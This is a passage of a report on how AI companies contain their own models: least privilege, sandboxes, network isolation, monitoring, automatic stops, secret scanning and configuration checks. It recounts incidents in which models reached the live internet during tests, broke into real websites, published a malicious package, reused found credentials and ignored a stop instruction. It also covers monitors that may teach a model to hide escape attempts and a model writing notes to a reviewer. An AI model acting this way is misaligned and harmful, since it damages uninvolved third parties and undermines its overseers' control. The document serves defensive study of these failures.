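Her slips are more likely to fall on the stores she uses every day, because she types familiar names, reuses her own scripts and picks from a list of recent files. If 70% of her slips fall on the 8 stores in daily use, the change will block at most 30% of them. It could block fewer, because she might already have temporary access to one of the other 392 stores, or the same mistake might lead her to request access and get it. If she were equally likely to write to any of the 400 stores by mistake, the change would block up to 98% of her slips (392 out of 400).

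More generally, if a share *s* of a person's slips involve access they keep, removing the rest of their access blocks at most 1 − *s* of their slips. This limit doesn't depend on how many permissions are removed. A company that cuts permissions by 98% may therefore block anywhere from hardly any to nearly all of the slips by its staff.

The benefit of removing extra access also depends on how much damage each slip does. Suppose the researcher makes 100 slips, 70 in her daily work and 30 outside it, and those 30 each do ten times as much damage as the others because the files belong to people who don't know she can change them and won't notice for days. Counting the damage from an ordinary slip as 1, the total is 70 + 300 = 370. Removing the extra access cuts it to 70, a reduction of 81%. If instead her 8 stores contain the company's most important training run, and slips there do ten times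 as much damage as those elsewhere, the total is 700 + 30 = 730. Removing the extra access then reduces the damage by only 30, or about 4%.

These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, least privilege limits how far a mistake reaches without making mistakes less frequent. The researcher still makes 100 slips, but up to 30 of them now end in a refusal instead of a damaged file. She also learns from the refusal at once that she was aiming at the wrong place. The 8 remaining stores need other protection against slips, such as backups and a ban on overwriting old files.

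### What companies could measure

A company could produce its own version of these numbers by comparing each account's permissions with what the account had used over the past three months, then checking which data stores people had damaged by mistake. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends keeping accurate records of employees' credentials and permissions, which would provide half the data for the comparison. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how much of its staff's access was unused when it announced cuts, or how much it removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the cuts were a minor cleanup or a major change.

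The closest thing to a measured benefit is Google's estimate that its Zero Touch Prod project could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. That would be a worthwhile improvement for a company of Google's size. The project requires every change to a live system to be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made by an engineer using an audited override. But the 13% figure is Google's own judgment about what might have happened, not a comparison of outages before and after. It also covers several controls together, so the share due to least privilege alone is unknown and could be much smaller. Outages are a poor guide to the risk of leaked weights or an AI agent with too much access.

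Access rules can also contain mistakes. Google lists its proxies' policies as a possible source of errors, and it gives teams templates and automatically generated settings that are secure by default. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing a policy before it takes effect. The team lists what a user such as a data analyst should and should not be able to do, then tries each action and checks the result against the list. A company should also be able to determine what any person can reach and who can reach any piece of data. With 400 stores per researcher, it will need software for either task.

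Rules that are too tight also cause problems. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers who have no good place to test their work will test it on the live system. A company that takes away a researcher's access to real data should therefore give her a substitute, such as a separate test environment with its own credentials, where a badly written test can't damage the real data.

### Safe defaults at Anthropic

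Anthropic plans controls to stop employees from accidentally running weakly protected agents. These controls deal with an unusual kind of access, the ability to run a model without its usual protections. Those protections now include a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other ways its staff use its most advanced models as agents.

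The company doesn't explain how the planned controls will work. If they follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, an employee who starts an agent without choosing settings would get the protected version. Someone who needs a less protected version, perhaps to measure how well a model can write malware, would have to request temporary permission.

An exception limited to a named project and a fixed period would be a clear improvement on the software flag that left the contractor platforms unprotected. It would probably have ended much sooner, either because it did not cover the contractors or because someone would have had to justify renewing it.

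### Standing access and shared code at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI already had a policy of least privilege and access grants that expired. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was still reducing standing privileges after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI had said in 2024 that research sometimes required exceptions, which it would offset with other controls. Exceptions without an end date can become standing access, and new systems can add more. OpenAI doesn't say whether either happened, but its experience suggests that a company can adopt the right principle and still have a lot of access to remove two years later.

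OpenAI has also faced criticism for how much its employees can read. In a November 2026 Reuters report, five people familiar with its practices said that anyone who could open its main code repository could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also said the main repository doesn't contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights.

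There is a good case for letting engineers read each other's code. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers learn from it, fix bugs outside their own area and make it harder for a colleague to write something inappropriate unnoticed. Reading code also doesn't break it, so accidents depend more on who can change the code and put it to use. In 2024, OpenAI required more than one person to approve changes to the code that ran its research infrastructure. If that rule still holds, broad reading access probably adds little to the risk of an engineer damaging a system by mistake.

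Broad internal access increases how much can escape at once. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which is reassuring only if those channels contained nothing sensitive. An honest employee can expose just as much by connecting an AI agent to an outside service and asking it to summarise everything the company has written about a problem. OpenAI could keep most of its code open to engineers while giving their agents access only to current projects.

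## Running models and code in sandboxes that are checked before use

Least privilege limits what an AI agent can do inside the company's systems. It does much less to protect everyone else, because an agent with an internet connection can attack an outside website without using any of the company's permissions. Sandboxes should prevent such attacks, but in several of the failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, a wrong setting had left the sandbox open, so the models did not have to break out.

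### What a sandbox separates

Suppose an engineer wants to run a program that a model has written. She can't be sure what it will do, so she runs it in a sandbox that separates it from the rest of the company in four ways, each of which she can undo with an ordinary mistake.

| What the sandbox separates | How it should work | A mistake that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The program sees only the files it needs, preferably as copies. | She connects a whole shared drive so that the program can read one dataset. |
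| Processes | The program can't see, change or stop other programs on the machine. | She gives it administrator rights because an installation failed without them. |
| Network | The program can reach only approved addresses, or none. | She opens the connection for a download and leaves it open. |
| Credentials | The sandbox contains no passwords or keys that work elsewhere. | She copies in a settings file that has a key in it. |

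Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data. Programs in a container share the kernel of the machine they run on, and the kernel lets each container see only its own files and processes. But a kernel is large and complicated, and a program that exploits a flaw in it may gain control of the whole machine, including every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that simulates the hardware, and that software usually has less to attack than a shared kernel. Virtual machines are generally the stronger barrier, though they take longer to start and use more memory.

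OpenAI combines restricted containers with lightweight virtual machines, traffic filters and identity checks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. After its July incidents, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It also gets pre-release models to try to escape so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

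However, stronger isolation would not correct any of the mistakes in the table. For example, replacing a container with a virtual machine does not close an open internet connection. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

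### The open connection at Irregular

The hacking tests behind Anthropic's July disclosure were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into another machine on a mock network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The security company Irregular supplied the environments, and a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the live internet.

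Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It doesn't explain the misunderstanding, so it isn't clear whether each company thought the other was responsible for closing the connection. The earliest incident was in April, and neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July.

In the first incident, Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers this the most harmful of the three incidents.

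In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, believing that the registry was part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The company had nothing to do with the test, and the model hadn't known it existed. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

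In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

These incidents happened in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate is low, but a company that runs this many tests can still expect to harm somebody.

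Anthropic later concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had deliberately switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, and it believes that those would have blocked what the models did. So when the configuration was wrong, little else was in place to stop an attack. Since April, Anthropic had been working to strengthen its own security, including by setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so the default block didn't cover the computers where these tests took place.

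In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests, despite assurances that they couldn't. One model broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs.

### How a shared belief defeats two safeguards

Two companies worked on each of these tests, which should have made an unnoticed mistake much less likely. Whether it did depends on how often both companies would fail for the same reason.

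Suppose two safeguards protect a test, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the safeguards fail together 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that defeats both. That cause alone makes both fail 1/10 × 1/100 of the time, or 1 time in 1,000. Each safeguard's remaining failures are independent and occur 9 times in 1,000, so they coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900, which is roughly eleven times the risk the company would have calculated by assuming independence.

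More generally, if each safeguard fails with probability *p* and a share *β* of its failures has a common cause, the probability that both fail is approximately:

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Reliability engineers call *β* the beta factor. When *p* is small, the first term soon outweighs the second, so adding safeguards with the same weakness achieves very little. A third safeguard that fails just as often and shares the common cause would improve the figure only from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. If all three were independent, the figure would be 1 in a million. The company would do better to keep two safeguards and halve the share of failures with a common cause, which would bring the figure to about 1 in 1,700.

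In the July incidents, Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection. But if both believe that a test is offline, neither has an obvious reason to check. If nine tenths of their failures came from shared beliefs like this one, both would fail about 1 time in 111, which is hardly better than relying on one company. These rates are invented, and neither company has published real ones, but the incidents suggest that shared beliefs account for well over a tenth of the failures.

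The same belief also weakened another possible safeguard, the model's own judgment. The prompt stated the belief as fact, which gave Claude a reason to explain away signs that its targets were real. Because several AI companies used Irregular's environment, one mistake there could affect all of them, however carefully each wrote its rules.

Asking more people to confirm that a test is offline would not solve this, because they may all be repeating what someone told them. The companies need at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, such as a program that tries to open a network connection from inside the sandbox. It will succeed if the sandbox is online, even if the sandbox is offline according to the contract, the prompt and every engineer involved.

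### Closing the network and testing it

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows internally. By default, hacking tests should run in a sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the interface the test software uses to communicate with the model.

This is default-deny, which applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to the network. If an engineer forgets to allow a route, the test fails and exposes the mistake. People will still want to open the network for convenience, as the researcher with the missing software package did. A company can make that less tempting by keeping approved copies of common packages inside the closed network.

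Anthropic also wants the keys to the model's interface kept outside the sandbox. A small program on another machine can add the key to each request, so the test works but the model never sees the key. This matters because a model may use credentials it finds. OpenAI reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, its model GPT-5.6 Sol found and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

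Under Anthropic's practices, testers should verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. Checking only when someone builds the sandbox is not enough, because people keep changing it and don't always test its security afterwards, as The Indian Express reported of OpenAI. A reasonable change to get one experiment running could leave the network open for the next, and the person running the next experiment might never hear about it.

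A good check would run on the same machine and under the same account as the test, try to reach several outside addresses, and prevent the test from starting if any attempt succeeded. It would have warned the engineer who copied an old configuration without noticing the open connection. The company should also occasionally run the check on a machine deliberately left open. Otherwise, nobody will know whether the check reports a closed network because the network is closed or because the check is broken.

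A simple connection test checks only the routes out of the sandbox that its designer thought of, so Anthropic asks testers to let the model look for others before the evaluation starts. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally with the whole sandbox inside another one.

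Testers should also confirm that the model can solve the exercise. This matters for safety because agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete. In the first and third incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. Testers could avoid the clash of names by giving fictional companies web addresses that end in ".test". Internet standards reserve that ending for testing, so no public website can use it. The addresses would look less realistic, which might make some exercises less informative.

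### Telling the model what it may do

Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the network, and if it is wrong, the model starts the test with false information. An instruction still applies when an engineer has made a mistake about the network, so a model that unexpectedly finds a connection has already been told not to use it and doesn't have to work out whether the connection is real.

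The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if its prompt had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute's prompt named the networks its agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the live internet connection the institute had given them. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause of the 19 events it found. Two of those events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

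Improving the wording of a model's instructions takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the model follows them. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. Clear instructions are therefore useful alongside a closed network, but they are a poor substitute for it.

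### Stopping a run that goes wrong

Until the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It now asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor, which can be another model or a set of fixed rules, should have a description of what the exercise allows. If a run goes beyond that, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

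The description could reintroduce a shared false belief. If its writer wrongly believes that the sandbox is offline and doesn't mention internet use, the monitor may ignore that activity when it matters. It is safer to list what the model may do and have the monitor treat everything else as a violation.

A company can detect a problem and still be slow to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this in less than 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards, Diario TI reports. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone cancelled it manually. A company should therefore test the automatic stop as well as the alarm, by staging a violation and measuring how long the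 run continues.

OpenAI now says that its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The output of the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. This is a good use of fail-safe defaults, since a failure in Control Room then interrupts research instead of leaving a model running unsupervised. However, the 35 seconds are counted from the instruction to halt, not from the model's first unauthorised action, and in September the alarm alone could have taken many times longer than that.

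Anthropic's classifier blocks suspicious actions before they run, which avoids this delay if it detects them. In October, the company reported that it had tested its new detection and blocking tools on the unintended actions it had just disclosed, and that the tools had stopped all of them. Passing this test is a sensible minimum requirement, but it is weak evidence of how well the tools would handle new behaviour, because Anthropic already knew what they had to catch.

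Monitoring is harder to use during training, when rewards shape the model's behavior. If the monitor ends a run whenever it detects an escape attempt, the model may learn to hide its attempts rather than stop making them. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't say how.

### Training without the internet

The controls described so far mostly guard against misconfigured sandboxes. Capable models have also escaped from sandboxes with no known misconfiguration by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI found that its models had reached the internet this way before they broke into Hugging Face. Checking the settings against a list would not have prevented this, since the settings could all be correct.

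In August, OpenAI responded with stricter requirements for the environments in which it trains and tests models. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes and for software that a model's output could compromise. To make its safeguards independent of each other, it designed its network controls so that an attacker who takes over one program or supporting service can't reach the internet through that alone. But OpenAI was still putting the requirements in place, and a month later one misconfigured service was enough to give the model in the September incident limited access. OpenAI has since added blocks to that service in two independent layers.

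After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. This policy, which OpenAI announced on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also covers most evaluations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI says it will keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

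Models that will later browse the web for customers need practice, so OpenAI built an "offline world", a large collection of stored and indexed web pages. Agents can search and browse it with their usual tools without touching a live site, so mistakes that would otherwise affect one are harmless. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had practised on a stored copy of the Philadelphia police page, its invented tip about a murder would not have reached the live site.

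OpenAI kept some connections between the training environment and outside systems for metrics, logging and authentication, which it uses to run and supervise its experiments. It then had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, giving them its code and configuration details. The agents found flaws in nearly all the remaining connections and used the flaws to reach the internet in limited ways, according to Business Standard. They also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI has patched software, tightened its network restrictions and informed the vendors, but outside evaluators caution that they haven't verified all the fixes, Diario TI reports.

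These agents had more information than a model would normally have during training, so the result doesn't mean that every model could have found the same routes. It is still a strong reason to treat each exception to a default-deny rule as a possible way out. Services such as logging need particular care because many sandboxes may depend on the same one, and a flaw in it could affect them all. A company can reduce the risk by removing unneeded connections and limiting what can pass through the rest.

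OpenAI could in principle go further and physically separate its data centres from the internet. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told *Fortune* that this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would be worth it.

Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October, until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and stopped using others. The decision followed a review of Claude's behavior with web access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that got around limits in the tool they used to fetch web pages, or reached data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic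 considers these cases much less serious than the July break-ins. They suggest that partial access is harder to enforce than no access, because someone has to decide in advance which of a model's many possible actions on a website to forbid.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI acknowledged on 18 November that the Hugging Face incident had shown isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that day, presents sandboxing as one safeguard alongside alignment, monitoring and measures that block dangerous actions. California sued the company the same week. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents, a claim that no court has yet examined.

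OpenAI's ban on internet access also ends once a model passes a safety review for internal use. Employees can then run the model with access to both the internet and company systems. The company monitors all internal use that involves tools, but if an employee gives the model a badly worded task, a closed network no longer contains the consequences.

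## Scanning configurations and code for errors and exposed secrets

An engineer usually writes a setting or a password into a file before any system uses it, so an automatic scanner can read the file first and block the change or warn about it. Because the scanner runs whether or not anyone suspects a problem, it can catch mistakes that people don't know they have made.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

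Suppose an engineer pastes an API key into a script to get it working. She means to remove the key but forgets and commits the file, which saves the key in the project's permanent history.

The simplest way to find the key is pattern matching. Keys for Stripe, a payments company, start with "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then a run of letters and digits, so a scanner can search for that pattern. Passwords have no fixed form, so the rules for finding them are much cruder. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) found rules that flagged the word "testpassword" and the standard Unix command "pwd".

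For keys without a known pattern, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. Machine-generated keys tend to score high, but the formula ignores character order, so it can't distinguish words from random characters. In an example from Basak and colleagues, the scanner TruffleHog scored "ThisIsAReallyLongString" at 4.11 and a long, random-looking string of mostly digits at 4.08.

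A scanner can then check whether a suspected key is live by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the key, someone should deal with it. A failed check is less conclusive, because the scanner may not know which service issued the key, or the key may work only inside the company's network. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), companies that prioritise only confirmed live keys miss 46% of critical secrets. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has an interest in such figures, but a company should still treat an unconfirmed key as a possible leak.

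### Blocking the commit and replacing the key

The key is easiest to stop on the engineer's own computer. A pre-commit hook is a program that runs when she tries to commit a change and rejects it if it contains a secret. Deleting the key and trying again takes her about a minute. But she can skip the hook or forget to install it, so a company should also scan when she pushes her commits to the shared server. Another scan can reject the finished software just before it goes live.

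Once the key is on the shared server, deleting it from the file achieves little, because the version history still contains it and colleagues may have copied it. The company has to revoke the key, which makes every copy useless, and issue a new one. Normally an engineer creates the new key first, moves the services over to it and then revokes the old one, so that nothing stops working. If the key is already public, she should revoke it immediately and accept the interruption.

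Many owners leave leaked secrets active for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Keys that expire within hours avoid most of this problem. The Frontier Model Forum advises AI companies to avoid static or persistent credentials.

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.5% of public commits contained a secret. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public repository.

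Exposed secrets are a problem in private repositories too. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, perhaps because people take less care when they expect only colleagues to see the code. It also found that 28% of incidents began entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack, where a scanner that reads only code will miss them. An AI agent with access to those tools can read the secrets as easily as an employee can.

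Agents can also put secrets into code. GitGuardian reported that 3.2% of the commits Anthropic's Claude Code helped write in 2025 contained a secret, about twice the overall rate. The rate peaked in August and had fallen to about the human level by December. For much of the year, these commits were about twice as long as those written by people alone, which may explain part of the difference.

### How accurate the scanners are

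A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. Basak and colleagues measured both for nine scanners on 818 public repositories, in which researchers had already labelled 4,457 distinct secrets. The table shows the results for five of the scanners.

| Scanner | Alarms | Precision | Recall (distinct secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
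| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 1% or less | 67% |

None of the nine scanners did well on both measures. Three quarters of the alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed nearly two thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found two thirds of them but raised one and a half million alerts, more than any security team could read.

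Some scanners missed secrets because of faulty rules. One rule expected the word "key" or "token" at the end of a secret, so it missed cases like api_key="xxxx", where the word came first. GitGuardian's ggshield skipped HTML files to reduce false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets. Other scanners had no rule for a particular service. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and says that protection inevitably lags behind new AI providers.

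Using two scanners helps because they miss different secrets. When Basak and colleagues compared Gitleaks, TruffleHog and SpectralOps, Gitleaks found 632 secrets that the other two missed, and TruffleHog found 334 that the other two missed. The company then has to handle false alarms from both scanners.

The 88% for Gitleaks is probably too high. *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out that researchers built the collection of labelled secrets using Gitleaks and TruffleHog, so a secret that both missed was less likely to be included. The paper's own tool, which traces where a program uses a value, found 86 secrets missing from the collection. The paper reports 92% precision and 90% recall for the tool, though its developers ran the test themselves.

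General-purpose language models can also find secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 credentials from the web code of 113 business applications. Claude Opus found 166 (86%), and a specialised scanner called SecretSifter found 151 (78%). Both results may be too high. A language model helped compile the list of credentials, so ones that such models tend to overlook may be missing. *SecretSifter* (2026), a later paper on the scanner, warns that its developers already knew which types of credential were present in the environment where they tested it.

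A company can get a better estimate for its own code by planting fake keys and counting how many the scanner reports.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company's staff make 100,000 commits in a month, 200 of which contain a live secret. The company's scanner has 88% recall, like Gitleaks, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other commits.

The scanner catches 176 of the 200 secrets and misses 24. It also flags 1% of the 99,800 clean commits, which produces 998 false alarms. Only 176 of its 1,174 alarms, or 15%, are real.

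More generally, if a share *b* of commits contain a secret, the scanner's recall is *r* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is:

*br* / (*br* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If engineers learn to be more careful with keys, a larger share of alarms will be false, because fewer commits will contain secrets. If 1.5% of commits contained a secret, the rate GitGuardian found on public GitHub, 57% of the same scanner's alarms would be real.

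Better recall barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If a scanner found all 200 secrets but still raised 998 false alarms, 17% of its alarms would be real. If the original scanner kept its 88% recall but its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, 64% of its alarms would be real.

At five minutes each, 998 false alarms take staff about 83 hours to handle. An engineer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 85% of the time and would finish her own work sooner. Habituation, the decline in attention to a warning that someone has seen many times without consequence, also encourages people to dismiss alarms. If staff wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real alarms, the company deals with only 132 of the 200 secrets, so its effective recall is 66%, regardless of the scanner's specified recall. Basak and colleagues cite an earlier warning that a high rate of false positives can lead to 100%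 false negatives, because people stop using the tool.

Anthropic faced a much lower base rate when it searched its records for more cases like its July break-ins. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic then had Claude review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, one more than it had disclosed in July, and nothing else as serious.

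Using a quick scan to choose cases for a more careful one is a sensible way to handle so many alarms. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed 30% of serious cases would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

A company can also sort alarms by their likely cause. When Anthropic searched the contractor conversations that had run without biology classifiers, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. Sorting the transcripts first saved a lot of reading, but it relied on the company's records of who was testing what.

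### Testing a configuration before and after it takes effect

Configuration checks need rules that a program can test, such as "A job that runs a model without classifiers must have no route to the internet." A program can read both settings and reject the combination, but it can't enforce an instruction as vague as "Take care with models that lack safeguards." With this check, the engineer who copied an old configuration for his hacking test would have seen the error when he saved the file.

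This check would have missed the change made by the researcher who opened the test network by hand on a Friday evening, because she changed the machine's settings and not the file. Catching that kind of change requires a second program that reads the machine's actual settings every few minutes and compares them with the approved file. Engineers call any difference "drift." The program can alert someone or restore the approved setting automatically. Automatic restoration would have closed her connection within minutes, but it can also undo an emergency repair, so the program should send alerts without restoring settings while someone is using break-glass access.

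Some faults appear only when a system is running. A company can therefore try a change on a small share of its machines or jobs before applying it everywhere. If a fault affects a share *q* of jobs, a trial of *n* jobs will include at least one affected job with probability:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Small trials usually catch faults that break nearly everything but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects 1 job in 500, a trial of 100 jobs has an 18% chance of including at least one affected job, and a trial of 1,500 has a 95% chance.

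With automatic rollback, a program monitors the trial and restores the previous configuration if, say, the error rate passes a set limit. This is quick, but it works only if the fault changes something the program measures. A training job that scores the wrong text, for example, may still run smoothly. Rollback also can't retrieve a key that someone has already copied.

People can also roll back changes if they have kept the earlier version. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the habit, and changed the training environments that had caused it.

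### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

The most detailed public example of configuration checks at an AI company comes from the overhaul of Anthropic's reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which its models train. Anthropic had expanded its checks from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. But by spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each environment the system flagged, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

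Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought, which some of the scoring programs had been able to see. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, citing Anthropic's risk update, says the error affected around 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

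Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a quick check, reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring programs received, would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of the samples contained reasoning, the formula above gives a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one. But the reader would have to know that reasoning didn't belong there, and the sample would have to represent all the environments. The earlier error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

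For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes the model's reasoning, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the scorer can probably see the reasoning. Like the connection test for sandboxes, this checks the system's behavior rather than its configuration. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it admits it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

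In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rewrote the underlying software and set a specification that every environment and its scoring now have to meet. It also added technical measures to make accidental training on reasoning less likely. Meanwhile, the teams that had built the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, which each repaired environment had to pass before returning to training. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including broken tasks, misconfigurations, and opportunities to cheat.

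A freeze is disruptive, but it prevents new faults while people work through the old ones. Re-certification also keeps a repaired environment out of training until it passes, whereas before the freeze an environment could stay in if a reviewer dismissed the flag.

Even so, Anthropic says that human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It doesn't say how often this happened or why. Rare faults probably don't explain the dismissals. If 10% of environments are faulty and the monitor catches 88% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to be nearly 10% for half its flags to be false. Either the monitor was much less accurate than that, or reviewers were rejecting flags they had good reason to believe. They may have been short of time or unwilling to hold up a colleague's work.

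Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the teams that own the environments to make the flags more precise. It makes sense to do both, because stricter criteria alone would add work for reviewers who already get too many false alarms. The company could also slip environments with known faults into the queue and count how many flags on them reviewers dismiss. That would show whether the monitor or the review needs more attention.

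### Reviewing changes before they merge

Anthropic also runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they merge into the shared codebase. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes how it reviews code more generally. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and people could no longer review it quickly enough.

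Several AI agents now read each proposed change, each looking for a narrow kind of fault. An agent has to write a proof that its finding is valid, which should reduce false alarms. As confidence in the findings grew, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Changes to some parts of the codebase still require human approval. People also check a sample of the changes that Claude approves, weighted towards the riskier ones.

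New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", in which a person has to approve their comments. This lets the company learn how often a reviewer is wrong before anyone relies on it. Staff also insert malicious changes to see whether the reviewers catch them.

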